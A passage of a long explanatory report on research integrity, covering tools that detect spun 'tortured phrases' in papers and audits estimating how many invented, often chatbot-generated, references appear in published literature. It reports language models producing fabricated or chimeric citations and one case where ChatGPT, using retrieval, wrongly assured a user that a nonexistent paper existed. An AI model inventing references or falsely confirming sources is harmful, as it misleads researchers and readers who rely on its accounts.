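| Hindawi | 857 | 759 | 89% |

The 35% retraction rate does not measure the screener's accuracy. The screener uses the same fingerprints at every publisher, yet about nine in ten of the papers it flagged at Hindawi have been retracted, compared with about one in a hundred at AIP. Its accuracy is unlikely to vary that much, so the differences must have more to do with how publishers respond to flagged papers. Some publishers also fail to record retractions in Crossref, the registry from which the screener takes this information, so a few of the low rates are underestimates.

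A high retraction rate among flagged papers is not fully independent evidence that the screener is right, because many publishers use the screener's list in their own investigations. A retraction notice that cites tortured phrases mainly shows that the editors agreed with the screener about what such phrases mean.

### Copied, or made afresh each time

When spun texts share a phrase, a likely explanation is that a spinner generated it independently for each. *Detection of tortured phrases in scientific literature* (Martel, Lentschat and Labbé, 2024) cites a 2014 finding that about 94% of the vocabulary in these tools is not regularly changed. Someone who spins "artificial neural network" this year may well get the same "counterfeit neural organization" that someone else got five years ago.

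The wording of the papers also supports this explanation. The retracted autism paper used both "arbitrary timberland" and "irregular woodland" for random forests, and the finance paper in *Microprocessors and Microsystems* used both "fake neural organization" and "counterfeit neural organization" for artificial neural networks. An author who picks up a term from an earlier paper would normally stick to it, whereas a program that picks a synonym anew each time would likely produce different ones, as Spinbot did with "damnation" and "hellfire".

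Some authors probably also copy tortured phrases from published papers. Cabanac reports that authors often defend their phrases by saying they "already exist in the scientific literature", which he calls the "normalization of deviance". This defense suggests that at least some of them have looked, but it is an excuse made after the fact and does not show that they found the phrases there before using them.

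The screener is also poorly suited to detecting copying. If an author copies one tortured phrase in good faith into an otherwise normal paper, the paper usually falls below the threshold and is among the 97% of papers with a match that never reach the public list. To find these cases, someone would have to trace citations among papers that contain the same rare phrase and nothing else suspicious. There is good evidence that software produces most tortured phrases afresh, but very little evidence about how many people then copy them.

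### After chatbots

Chatbots paraphrase much better than spinners. In a passage about machine learning, "forest" is extremely likely to follow "random", so established terms like this are among the easiest things for a language model to get right, while a spinner treats them like any other pair of words.

Cabanac tried to make language models produce tortured phrases and failed. He mentioned this when he objected to a retraction notice in which the publisher Sage blamed a large language model for the phrases in a paper on coronary arteries. The paper came out in February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT was released. Sage corrected the notice in January 2026.

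A model can produce tortured phrases if a user insists. Besançon, who works on data visualisation, had one replace every word in the abstract of his essay with a synonym. "Visualization research" became "visual analytics inquiry" and "polluted research" became "tainted scholarship". This is compatible with Cabanac's result if Cabanac asked for ordinary paraphrases, as a plagiarist would, because someone who only wants to pass a plagiarism checker has no reason to demand a synonym for every word.

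Tortured phrases continued to appear after 2022. By mid-October 2023, Martel and colleagues had counted 1,278 flagged papers from that year. Journals can take a long time to publish, so authors might have written many of these before ChatGPT existed. That explanation is much weaker for conferences held in 2024. The screener has flagged 657 papers from one 2024 IEEE conference on computing and networking, and 418 from another on optimisation and wireless communication. IEEE has retracted 583 of the 657 and all of the 418. *Year after year*, a conference contribution on the screener's results, describes conference series that accept such papers in one edition after another. Perhaps the people who supply these papers already had a routine that worked and saw no need to change it.

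Papers written or rewritten with chatbots contain other traces. The most obvious are scraps of the chatbot's interface, such as "Regenerate Response", which the screener had found in more than 70 papers when Cabanac described its results in *Problematic Paper Screener* (2025). A change in vocabulary is far more common. *How Much Are LLMs Changing the Language of Academic Papers After ChatGPT?* (2025) tracked 12 words across six databases and found that "delve" increased by 1,500% between 2022 and 2024, "underscore" by 1,000% and "intricate" by 700%.

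Words like "delve" are real words that many people used correctly before 2022, so their frequency can show that chatbots have influenced thousands of papers, but not that a chatbot wrote any particular one. Authors also adapt their wording. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, found that "delve" became much less frequent in abstracts soon after people pointed it out in early 2024, while the less conspicuous "significant" kept increasing.

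If the number of papers with tortured phrases eventually falls, it could mean that fewer people are disguising plagiarism, or that the same number are doing it with better software.

### Other detectors

Three groups have tried to improve on searching a database for a list of phrases, and another project has extended the list to new fields.

*Screening Articles for Tortured Phrases With a Regular Expressions–Based Detector*, by Clausse, Cabanac and colleagues, describes a program that uses the same list, which by then had more than 7,000 entries, but not the database. The program turns each fingerprint into a regular expression, a pattern that a computer can match against text, and searches the article directly. Publishers can therefore run it on manuscripts without paying for Dimensions.

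They compared it with the screener on articles that Hindawi published from 2020 to 2022. The new program flagged 2,455 articles. The screener flagged 1,948 of these and another 916 that the program did not. Both methods flagged 58% of the combined total, which is low given that they use the same list. Of the 200 results the team has examined so far, 48 were false matches caused by faults in the database's index or in the screener's queries. In another 52, the new program had missed a phrase, partly because it ignores figures, tables and reference lists. The remaining 100 were "true positives", but this only means that both methods found listed expressions in the same article. The comparison tests how well a computer can find a phrase, not whether the paper is plagiarised.

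Martel and colleagues wanted to find tortured phrases that are not on any list. They first measured how closely related the words in a phrase are, expecting "big" and "data" to be more closely related than "colossal" and "data". Established terms scored higher on average, at 0.289 against 0.136 for tortured phrases, but the two groups overlapped too much to classify individual phrases reliably by score.

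Their second method worked better. It hides one word of a sentence at a time and has SciBERT, a language model trained on scientific papers, predict it. If the actual word ranks low among the model's predictions, the program flags the whole noun phrase containing it. On the test sentences, the method found 87% of the tortured phrases (its recall), and 61% of the phrases it flagged were tortured (its precision). It missed "convoluted neural system" and wrongly flagged "brain tumor".

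Precision would be lower in everyday use. The researchers built their test from sentences that had gone through spinners, so tortured phrases were common in it. In a normal paper nearly every phrase is sound, so even a low error rate would produce more false alarms than real finds. Martel and colleagues propose that the program only suggest candidates and that experts decide which to add to the fingerprint list. Four false suggestions in ten are tolerable for that purpose.

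Maiti and colleagues tried to recover the original term as well. They also use SciBERT, and give a phrase of N pieces the score

S = (1/N) × Σ log P(piece | the text around it)

which is the average logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to each piece. Genuine scientific terms had scores around −4.5, and most tortured phrases were below −9. The researchers set the limit at −8. With natural logarithms, this corresponds to a typical probability of about one in 3,000 per piece. At a limit of −5, the program flagged real terms such as "eigenvalue decomposition".

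For each flagged phrase, the program searches a collection of genuine papers for the likely source, finds the sentence there closest in meaning, and picks the group of up to five words that best matches the phrase. In one example, it turned "malignant growth cell lines" back into "cancer cell lines". It restored the right term in 71 of 300 test sentences (23.67%), while SciBERT alone, without a source, restored none.

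Even this figure probably overstates how well the program would work in practice. The researchers gave it the correct source document for each of the 300 sentences, which an investigator would first have to find, and 60% of the examples were artificial. One success they highlight is recovering "intelligence demonstrated" as the original of "synthetic cognition", but that is not a term and looks like a fragment of a definition of artificial intelligence. For an investigator, though, finding the source would matter more than restoring the exact term, because the two passages side by side are much better evidence of plagiarism than an improbable phrase.

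In the humanities and social sciences, Clausse, Badalova and colleagues looked for abbreviations that no longer fit the words in front of them, as in "World Exchange Association (WTO)". They took 135 abbreviations with their full forms from two social science thesauri, ran them through Spinbot and kept the 121 that it altered. These matched 543 documents in Dimensions, and 42 older fingerprints from the same fields matched another 107. The researchers removed irrelevant and inaccessible documents, read the rest and found 26 problematic ones.

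The researchers found one more affected document in an education journal and five in a German repository of 87,233 documents. A program marked 9,322 of the repository's documents as containing mismatched abbreviations, but most of the 5,048 that the team checked were false alarms. Many had translated the name of a foreign institution and kept its original abbreviation, such as "National Centre for Scientific Research (CNRS)". Terms are also less fixed in the social sciences. The researchers first took "internal war" for a tortured version of "civil war", then learned that both are genuine concepts. The total of 32 documents could mean that the problem is rare in these fields or, equally, that this method is bad at finding it there.

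### What a list of phrases cannot do

The screener can only find phrases that somebody has already noticed and listed. The first phrases listed were mostly from computer science because computer scientists collected them, and other fields appeared unaffected until people who knew their vocabulary joined the search. The screener's totals are therefore minimum figures, and those for poorly covered fields may be far too low.

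The social science project suggests a partial way around this. If spinners rarely change their vocabulary, investigators can run a whole glossary through Spinbot and collect the tortured versions before anyone publishes them. This only works for programs that investigators know about and can use. It would also have to cover many variants. Cabanac and colleagues list five words that appear for "signal" and three for "noise", counting the correct words themselves, which gives 14 wrong versions of "signal to noise" alone.

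The list is also public, so that publishers can check manuscripts against it before accepting them. A paper mill can download it too, check its own manuscripts and replace any listed phrases. Cabanac and colleagues predicted in 2021 that screening would start an arms race, and a fraudster can now largely evade screening against the list by switching from a spinner to a chatbot.

A word search also cannot distinguish between using a phrase and quoting it. Besançon's essay mentions so many tortured phrases that he expects the screener to flag it, and he relies on the human check to clear him. A publisher that automatically rejected every match would turn away the papers that warn about the problem. If the screener exempted papers that cite the 2021 study, plagiarists could avoid being flagged by citing it.

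## How invented references get into papers, and how many there are

A chatbot that paraphrases well leaves no tortured phrases for the Problematic Paper Screener to find, but it may add invented references, which are entries in a reference list for publications that do not exist. Every word in such an entry can be ordinary English, and every name can belong to a real researcher, so no list of odd phrases will catch it. Someone has to search for the publication and fail to find it. Because searches also fail for many innocent reasons, invented references are hard to count. Estimates of how common they are range from about 0.004% of all references to 17%, a figure its author has since withdrawn.

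### How a model assembles a reference

A model that answers without retrieval writes references as it writes everything else, by picking likely next pieces of text. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) explain in *GHOSTCITE* that references have a rigid format and that each research field has authors, conferences and technical terms that are very likely to appear in them. The model can fill each slot with something typical of the field, but nothing in the process requires the author, title and page numbers to come from the same publication.

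Models are more likely to cite famous papers correctly, because their training data repeats the details so often that the correct author list is also the most likely one. Xu and colleagues found this when they asked 13 models from 2024 and 2025 for lists of references in 40 areas of computer science. The valid references that came up repeatedly were to well-known papers such as "U-Net" and "NeRF". The models did worst on recent work. Of the references they dated to 2000, 27.61% were invalid, compared with 98.75% of those they dated to 2025, because their training data can have contained very little from that year.

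Half of the 331,809 references that the researchers could check were invalid. The rate ranged from 14.23% for a DeepSeek model to 94.93% for a Tencent one. Grok 4 got every reference in artificial intelligence wrong, mostly by combining parts of the example papers in the prompt. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, ran a similar test on ten models and found rates between 11.4% and 56.8%. Most of the models in the first test now have successors, which may do better.

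These figures come from asking models for a bare list of references. The rate in published papers is far lower, because authors get their references from many places and check at least some of them.

### Real parts that do not belong together

Some invented references are made up entirely. Others are chimeric, meaning they combine parts of real publications. The corrected version of *The 17% Gap* (İlter, 2026) describes several chimeric references in recent surveys of research on language models. One is built around REPE, the name of a real contribution to the field, and lists a real venue. Its DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers register for each article, starts with the right publisher's prefix. The authors, title, venue and DOI are each plausible for the topic, but they do not belong together, and no such publication exists.

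Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Our Foundations*, print an example from computing education that is even harder to catch:

| Element | What the reference gives | What is true |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | David Weintrop, Shriram Krishnamurthi, Armando Fox | All three are prominent in the field, but none of them wrote this paper |
| Title | "Programming Is Hard – Or at Least It Used to Be", with its subtitle | Real |
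| Venue and year | SIGCSE Technical Symposium, 2023 | Correct |
| DOI | A complete identifier | Correct, and leads to the real paper |

Of the 30 invented references that Denny and colleagues found, 17 had a real title but at least some false authors. A program that searches for such a title will find a real paper, and a reader who clicks on the DOI will land on the same one, so only someone who compares the authors will notice the error. Seven of the 17 had at least one correct author. Another of the 17 gave page numbers 974 to 980, although no paper in the proceedings it cited starts on page 974.

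When the title has changed too, the outcome depends on how strictly the software compares titles. A common measure is

similarity = 100 × (1 − d / L)

where d is the number of single characters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one title into the other, and L is the length of the longer title. Two 60-character titles that are six changes apart score 90. İlter counts 85 or more as a match, and found that a chimeric reference can score between 50 and 85 against the real work, which looks like a minor discrepancy. Comparing authors as well helps only if the search finds the real work. Five of İlter's chimeric references had titles so altered that it did not, and a program then reports "not found", exactly as it would for a genuine but obscure workshop paper.

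An identifier can mislead in the same way. Two of the chimeric references carried the correct arXiv number of the work they distort. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) shows a reference whose arXiv number, ending in 12345, belongs to a different paper. A check that only tests whether the identifier works would pass all three.

A garbled reference does not prove that a language model wrote it. One survey in İlter's audit attributes a *Nature* feature on generative AI to "Jo, A.", although Stokel-Walker and Van Noorden wrote it. Pawel Jońca illustrated the feature, so software that collects publication data probably mistook his credit for the author's and cut his name at the accented letter. Xu and colleagues found the same wrong title for a paper on a method called AugMix in 16 papers. The error likely comes from the "cite" button on OpenReview, the website that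 hosts the paper, which gives the wrong title.

### Past the author and the reviewer

Xu and colleagues also surveyed researchers and got 94 usable responses. Of these respondents, 39 said they paste in reference data without checking it. Among the 75 who used AI tools for research, 13 cited unread papers that a tool had suggested. Of the 30 who answered as reviewers, 23 did not check references thoroughly and 24 had never suspected a fake one.

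The percentages are rough because the sample is small and the researchers recruited part of it on social media. People also tend to make themselves look more careful than they are, so the true figures could well be worse. Xu and colleagues also write that participants who used AI inserted invalid references at higher rates, but a questionnaire can't show that.

The reviewers' habits are understandable. Xu and colleagues needed 16 people and about a month to check 2,530 suspicious references by hand. A reviewer may face 50 references in a single paper and must also assess the methods and results.

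### An excess over the baseline

The largest audit, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), took 111 million references from 2.5 million papers and counted how many it could not match to any known publication, month by month from 2020. It did not try to determine which references were invented.

The researchers compared titles only. A first search of an index built from the databases Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex matched 95.1% of the references. A language model then removed entries that were probably not academic works, such as news articles, which cut the unmatched share to 2.33%. Better extraction of the titles reduced it to 1.54%. Finally, the researchers looked up the rest in Google Scholar and accepted a reference if it had a matching record there or if several papers had cited a work with that title.

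What remained was a mixture of invented references, badly formatted ones and real works that no database lists. Language models can't be responsible for much of this before 2023, and until late 2022 the unmatched share was fairly stable. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat the earlier level as the normal rate of error and everything above it as invented:

invented share = unmatched share now − unmatched share before 2023

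Suppose 100 of every 10,000 references had no match before 2023 and 139 have none now. The estimated rate of invented references is then 39 per 10,000, or 0.39%. The software can't distinguish those 39 from the other 100, so nobody can say which they are. Epidemiologists estimate heatwave deaths the same way, by subtracting the usual number of deaths for the season from the total, without determining what killed each person.

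By August 2025, the excess had reached these levels:

| Collection | Papers | References | Invented share | Invented references that month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing preprints) | 1,465,145 | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology preprints) | 261,928 | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social science and law working papers) | 421,698 | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
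| PubMed Central (biomedical journal articles) | 374,807 | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The SSRN rate stands out, but it is apparently based on the least data. If 767 references were 1.91% of the total, SSRN had only about 40,000 references that month. The PubMed Central papers are a 10% random sample. On average, 0.27% of the sample's references would be well under 1,000 a month, so the researchers must have scaled that count up to the whole archive.

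Zhao and colleagues estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. Their data end in August, so they had to assume that the trend continued until December. The estimate also depends heavily on the PubMed Central sample, which supplies nearly two thirds of the August total. Rounding the estimate to 150,000 would better reflect its precision.

The method assumes that ordinary errors stayed at their old rate, which may not be true. For example, if authors started citing more brand-new preprints and databases were slow to list them, the unmatched share would rise even if no one invented references. But it is hard to see why that would happen in four collections at once. The invented share also correlates with estimated use of language models across arXiv subfields (r = 0.441), and individual papers with more traces of such use have more unmatched references. The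 rise is therefore well established, but its exact size depends on that assumption about ordinary errors.

Other features of the method make the estimate too low. The method compares only titles, so it would accept the reference to Weintrop and his supposed co-authors. The Google Scholar step also accepts an invented title once several papers have cited it, and Zhao and colleagues found that such citation-only entries are becoming more common.

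Invented references are spread thinly across papers. On arXiv, the share of papers in which at least half of the references had no match rose by only 0.1 percentage points, while the share with a few unmatched references, up to 10% of the list, rose by 3.6 points. Researchers who wrote affected arXiv papers had published 62.1% less before 2023 than those who wrote comparable papers. By contrast, where a name in an invented reference belonged to an identifiable researcher, that researcher had 68.8% more publications than those named in comparable real references. This is what one would expect if models fill in the author names that appear most often in their training data.

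### The audit in *The Lancet*

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues tried to identify individual fake references. Their audit, published in *The Lancet* in May 2026, covered nearly 2.5 million articles from January 2023 to February 2026 in the open-access part of PubMed Central. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), their software looked up each reference's identifier and compared the title on record with the title the paper gave. If the titles differed and several filters found no innocent explanation, the software searched for the cited title in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. It counted the reference as fabricated if none of them contained it.

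The team found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, 91% of which had only one or two. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025, and reached one in 277 between January and mid-February 2026. In the worst case that CIDRAP mentions, an article on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references that the team checked did not exist. All 18 fitted the article's narrow topic and named real urologists as authors.

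The share of papers with a fabricated reference rose tenfold, from one in 2,828 to one in 277. News reports also described the rise as twelvefold, but that figure applies to the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers, as the librarian Tay makes clear. That number rose from about 4 in 2023 to 51.3 at the end of 2025 and 56.9 in early 2026. Someone who reads "56.9 per 10,000" as the share of papers will overestimate it by more than half, because some papers contain several fabricated references.

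The audit and the Zhao study both cover PubMed Central, but their estimates differ by a factor of about twenty. Topaz and colleagues checked about 39 references per paper, so their 51.3 fakes per 10,000 papers is around 0.013% of references. Zhao and colleagues put the share at 0.27% a few months earlier.

Most of the gap probably comes from the references that Topaz and colleagues left out. They checked only those with a PubMed identifier and excluded the other 23%, according to HealthDay's *audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026). A paper that does not exist has no PubMed identifier, so an invented reference could get into the audit only if a person or program had attached a real paper's identifier to it. A reader made this point in the comments on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*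 (2026), and suggested that publishers' matching software adds most of these identifiers by mistake. The same reader had found more than 300 suspicious articles by searching for reference lists in which "Doe J" and "Smith J" appear as co-authors.

The team found that 91% of its flags were correct but, as Practical Neurology notes, did not test how many fabricated references it missed. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, told Retraction Watch that the letter lacked "considerable details about the methods". The count of 4,046 is therefore good evidence that fabricated references are increasing in the biomedical literature, but a poor estimate of how many there are. The Zhao estimate is probably much closer to the true number.

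The two groups agree that the steepest rise began in mid-2024, but explain the date differently. Topaz and colleagues point out that journals take 100 to 200 days to publish a paper, so papers written with the first chatbots would have appeared around then. That can't be the whole explanation, because preprints go online within days and show the same timing. Zhao and colleagues suggest the cause was a new kind of tool that searches the web and compiles references on its own. Neither study can test this. Some biomedical cases look like the work of paper mills, including 11 papers in one surgical journal that share two core authors and contain 15 fabricated references.

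### Conference papers

Computer scientists have audited their own conferences most closely. Sakai and colleagues examined all 17,842 papers from six language-processing conferences run by the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) and its branches. They kept only references that mentioned arXiv or an ACL venue, flagged those with no matching title in the databases, and checked the flagged ones by hand. The number of papers with at least one invented reference rose from 20 (0.28%) in 2024 to 275 (2.59%) in 2025, and the share was 3.7% at the last conference of 2025.

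The auditors stopped checking a paper once they had found one fake reference, so their audit gives no rate per reference. Only 295 of the 2,950 papers flagged by the software turned out to have an invented reference. The chance was about 5% for papers with one flagged reference and 61% for those with four, since scanning errors rarely affect several references in the same list.

Xu and colleagues examined 56,381 papers from eight conferences on machine learning and computer security between 2020 and 2025. They found 739 invalid references in 604 papers (1.07%). That percentage doesn't measure the share of papers with machine-made references. Of the 739 references, 136 are real works with wrong details. More importantly, the share of papers with invalid references was already between 0.76% and 0.98% in every year up to 2024, including the years before ChatGPT. It rose only in 2025, to 1.61%.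 Subtracting the earlier average of 0.89%, as Zhao and colleagues would, leaves an excess of 0.72 percentage points, or about 105 of the 14,607 papers published that year.

*Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) reports much higher numbers. In its audit, about one in twenty papers from the 2025 editions of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, and USENIX Security had at least two references that were probably invented. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting machine-written text, scanned 4,841 NeurIPS papers and confirmed 100 invented references in about 51 of them, or only 1%, although it says it found hundreds.

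The definitions explain part of the difference. Russinovich and colleagues also count references with a real title but a substantially wrong author list, most of which Xu and colleagues would miss because their software compares only titles. The one-in-twenty figure is also less certain than the hand-checked figures, because it relies on references judged "probably invented" rather than "confirmed". *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) reports a small test in which the program that Russinovich and colleagues developed wrongly flagged about half of the real references. Russinovich and colleagues added further checks in their own audit, so its error rate may be lower.

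In their study of computing education, Denny and colleagues counted the most cautiously. They started with 113,588 references in 5,225 publications since 2021, selected 464 candidates, and accepted only those that contained demonstrably false details. The 30 that remained were in 14 papers, all published in 2025 or 2026. At the field's largest conference, the SIGCSE Technical Symposium, the number of these references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. The true totals must be higher, because the team examined references with no match in the publisher's own records only if they named a computing education venue.

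### Rates per reference and rates per paper

The results look less contradictory with their units side by side. Some of these percentages follow from the published counts.

| Audit | What it counts | Share of references | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Titles not found, above the pre-2023 level | 0.21% to 1.91% in August 2025 | No single figure |
| Topaz and colleagues | Titles not found, among references with a PubMed identifier | 0.004% | 0.11% overall, 0.36% in early 2026 |
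| Sakai and colleagues | Works not found, or at least two key details wrong | Not measured | 0.28% in 2024, 2.59% in 2025 |
| Xu and colleagues | Titles not found or wrong | 0.03% | 1.07% overall, 1.61% in 2025 |
| Russinovich and colleagues | Works not found, or author lists substantially wrong | Usually below 1% | About 5% with at least two, at two conferences in 2025 |
| Denny and colleagues | Demonstrably false details | 0.03% | 0.27% |

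A tiny share of references can affect a noticeable share of papers. If each of a paper's n references had the same independent chance r of being invented, the share of papers with at least one would be

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If 0.1% of references are invented and each paper has 40 references, the formula gives 3.9% of papers with at least one invented reference. This is an upper limit, because invented references cluster. An author who accepts one unchecked suggestion is likely to accept another, so the same number of fakes affects fewer papers. A headline of "one in 277 papers" can't be compared with "0.27% of references", even though the numbers look similar, because only the first counts papers.

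None of these audits checks whether a real reference supports the claim it is cited for. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that inaccurate or biased citations of real papers are the "bigger and more important problem".

### The 17% that was 0.14%

In January 2026, İlter reported a far higher rate than any of these in a preprint covering 50 surveys of research on language models and generative AI. İlter classed 939 of the surveys' 5,514 citations (17.0%) as "phantoms" that led to no publication, and argued that the true rate was probably higher. İlter also calculated that half of all citations would be unverifiable after 3.7 generations of papers.

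The preprint itself contained a reason for doubt. It described 737 of the 939 phantoms as real papers whose text had been damaged when software extracted it from the PDF. It classed only 48 as pure inventions, which is less than 1% of the citations.

İlter repeated the audit after a question from a reader, Rafał Wrona, and published the result in November. This time the references came from the LaTeX source files in which the papers were written, where each reference is a separate entry. Of 9,012 references, 13 (0.14%) were fabricated or probably fabricated.

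İlter then traced all 939 original phantoms. The software could now match 652 of them to the works they cited. Another 42 were real works with a wrong identifier, items such as web pages, or references that the software could not check. İlter reviewed 37 more by hand and found none of them fabricated. The remaining 208 did not correspond to any reference and seem to have been scraps of tables, captions and broken lines that the first program had mistaken for citations.

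So none of the 939 was a fabricated reference. The first audit had also missed the real fabrications. It had extracted no citations from 16 of the 50 papers, and those papers contained nine of the 13 fabricated references.

The program made simple mistakes in reading DOIs. PDF extraction often drops the space after a DOI, and the program's search pattern allowed letters, dots and slashes to continue the identifier. It therefore treated a DOI and the web address printed after it as one identifier, which did not resolve. Of 154 supposedly invented identifiers, 116 had text stuck to the end in this way and 33 were cut short. The preprint also gave its period as 16 months, but the papers came from about four and a half months, which is too short to show a stable trend.

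İlter withdrew the 17% figure, the breakdown of its causes, the equilibrium and the half-life. The new rate of 0.14% is based on only 13 cases, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.08% to 0.25%. The real uncertainty is wider because the cases cluster in a few papers. No second person checked the verdicts. Still, unlike the 17% figure, the new rate is well within the range of the other audits.

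Any audit that reads PDFs can make this error, because damaged titles and dead identifiers look like signs of invented references. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, a study of chatbots' orthodontic advice, shows the same effect on a smaller scale. Counting failed database queries as missing publications raised the apparent rate of invented references from 74.2% to 89.8%. Sakai and colleagues also worked from PDFs, but they checked each paper's flagged references until they confirmed a fake, and discarded nine in ten of the flagged papers as a result.

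The 17% figure was public for about ten months. It does not seem to have entered the main research on the subject, since Zhao and colleagues, Denny and colleagues, and Badalova and Mayr do not cite the preprint. It may still have reached blogs, talks or lesser-known papers, and correcting the preprint would not change those.

### Moderators and journals

Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that moderators at the preprint server arXiv had rejected. By August 2025, 2.2% of the references in these manuscripts were invented, several times the share in accepted papers. The moderators don't systematically check reference lists, but the papers they reject for other flaws tend to have more invented references. The researchers estimate that 78.8% of invented references still pass moderation, because the moderators accept far more manuscripts than they reject.

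To see what journals do about invented references, the researchers took 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references and compared them with their published versions in PubMed Central. Of the invented references, 85.3% were still there. The comparison doesn't show whether the rest disappeared because a reviewer noticed them or because the author happened to cut the paragraph. Multiplying the two percentages wouldn't give the share that survives both stages, because they describe different servers and different papers.

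Invented references were clearly rarer in the top tenth of journals by impact and more common in the bottom tenth. Among the journals in between, the rate varied from 0.11% to 0.24% with no consistent trend.

ACL checked the references in the final versions of papers accepted for its 2026 conference and found that more than 100 of the papers cited works that do not exist, according to Badalova and Mayr. All of those papers had already passed peer review.

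## How a paper that does not exist collects citations

A paper that does not exist can have dozens or even hundreds of citations. Later authors can copy an invented reference once a journal has printed it, which could explain such counts, but in the two best-documented cases most of the citing authors seem to have got the reference some other way.

### A formatting example with 398 citations

In the older case, which did not involve chatbots, Elsevier made up a reference to show the correct format in its author guidelines. The reference was to "The art of writing a scientific article", supposedly published in 2000 by Van der Geer, Hanraads and Lupton in volume 163 of the *Journal of Science Communications*. Pieter Kroonenberg, a retired statistician at Leiden University, noticed it because he had once had a colleague called John van de Geer. He couldn't find the paper. The only journal with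 a similar name had started in 2002, and the second author did not seem to have written anything else.

By October 2017, 398 papers in the citation database Web of Science cited the nonexistent paper. *The mystery of the phantom reference* (Harzing and Kroonenberg, 2017) describes how Anne-Wil Harzing, a professor of international management, worked out why. Nearly 90% of the 398 were conference papers, and almost two thirds of those had appeared in Procedia, an Elsevier series for which conference organisers choose the papers. These were about 240 of the 85,000 papers in the series.

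She then looked at the 20 citing papers with the most citations and was able to read 12 of them. Six had the nonexistent article at the very top of the reference list and three at the very bottom. Four never mentioned it in the text, and one of those did not list it either. Finding it so often at the top or bottom made her wonder whether the authors had added it at all. She found the explanation in the submission template for a conference on renewable energy, a complete sample paper whose references included Van der Geer. Authors were supposed to replace everything in the template with their own text, but some forgot to delete the sample references. Two of the 12 papers also still listed the template's sample book and book chapter.

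Harzing and Kroonenberg blame "sloppy writing and sloppy quality control". Many of the authors had little experience of publishing in English, the conferences probably checked very little, and universities reward publications listed in Web of Science.

The template does not fully explain the eight papers that cited the article in support of unrelated statements, on subjects such as semiconductors or blood pressure. Harzing suspects that numbered references caused these citations, perhaps together with a bug in typesetting software. If the example stayed at number 1 in the reference list, a "1" that the author had meant for another paper would point to Van der Geer. In her follow-up, *The phantom reference strikes again*, Harzing (2019) found more than 500 citations. The reference was first on the list in six of the eight recent articles that used it to support a statement, which fits her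 explanation fairly well. The authors who answered Retraction Watch's questions for *The “phantom reference”* all said the citation was a mistake, and one thought he had mixed up two similar references.

So very few authors copied the reference from another paper. Hundreds got it from a common source, and correcting one paper would not have corrected the others. The likely exception is a pair of articles among the 12 that are nearly identical word for word, where the reference was presumably copied with the rest of the text.

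A recent Canadian case looks similar. According to *Education report calling for ethical AI use contains over 15 fake sources*, one of the report's sources was an example from a University of Victoria style guide, whose first page warns that many of its citations are fictitious. It is unclear whether a person or a chatbot copied the citation from the guide.

### How Google Scholar lists a paper that nobody wrote

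Google Scholar extracts the reference lists of the papers it collects and tries to match each reference to a paper it already has. If it finds no match, it can create an entry from the reference alone, as Tay explains in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*. The entry is labelled "CITATION" and usually has no link to a text. It shows the title, authors and year given by the citing papers, and the number of papers that cite it. Tay guesses that Google probably waits until several papers have cited a work before creating an entry.

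The entries have a legitimate purpose, since many stand for real works that Google has never accessed, such as print-only books. Some of them are for Tay's own blog posts. Entries for works that do not exist also predate Google Scholar. In *Theory of citing*, Simkin and Roychowdhury (2011) admit that a dataset of over 24,000 physics papers they had once reported included 5,735 that were only misprinted references to real papers. These had three citations each on average.

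An author who checks a doubtful reference may find such an entry, complete with authors, a year and a few dozen citations, and may well conclude that the paper exists. Sakai and colleagues found a Google Scholar entry for a 2024 conference paper that does not exist, and point out that authors can cite such a paper without knowing it is fake. Han, Manoharan and colleagues make the same point in *When Citations Lead Nowhere*, after finding references they could not verify in 69 of more than 3,200 papers, mostly about AI in education. Library software can also make a fake paper seem real, because a link beside the reference may open what looks like a catalogue record, from which a reader can try to order a copy.

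Chatbots rarely retrieve a nonexistent paper's Google Scholar entry, because Google Scholar blocks most automated searches, but they can find the papers that cite it. When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to locate one such paper, it answered that the paper existed and gave as its source a journal's web page that merely cited it. Retrieval is supposed to prevent confabulation, but in this case it made an invented reference look confirmed. The paid version sometimes identified the paper as fake, because it found a social media post exposing it, but the answer changed with the wording of the question.

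Unlike some databases, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar apparently do not create entries for references they can't match, so research tools that search only those two are less exposed to nonexistent papers. But if the matching is too loose, these databases can count a fake reference as a citation of a real paper with a similar title.

### Forty-three citations of "Education governance and datafication"

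The nonexistent paper in that test had 43 citations in Google Scholar. Ben Williamson, who edits an education journal, came across it in December 2025, when a submitted manuscript cited him as the author of "Education governance and datafication". He never wrote it, though he works on all three subjects in its title and has published in the journal that the reference named. In *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation*, Williamson (2026) says that a quick web search then turned up the same title with a different year and journal, and with Nelli Piattoeva as co-author. He has written with Piattoeva, but they did not write this paper.

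All 41 citing papers that one reader could trace dated from 2024 or later, give or take a day, and almost all were from 2025. The reader was replying in the comments to Tay, who had noticed that two of the citing papers were apparently from 2019 and 2021. Tay took this as a sign that people had been producing and copying such references before ChatGPT, but warned that the dates might be wrong. The reader answered that both were wrong. The 2019 citation was apparently of a different work, and the journal had received the "2021" article in 2025.

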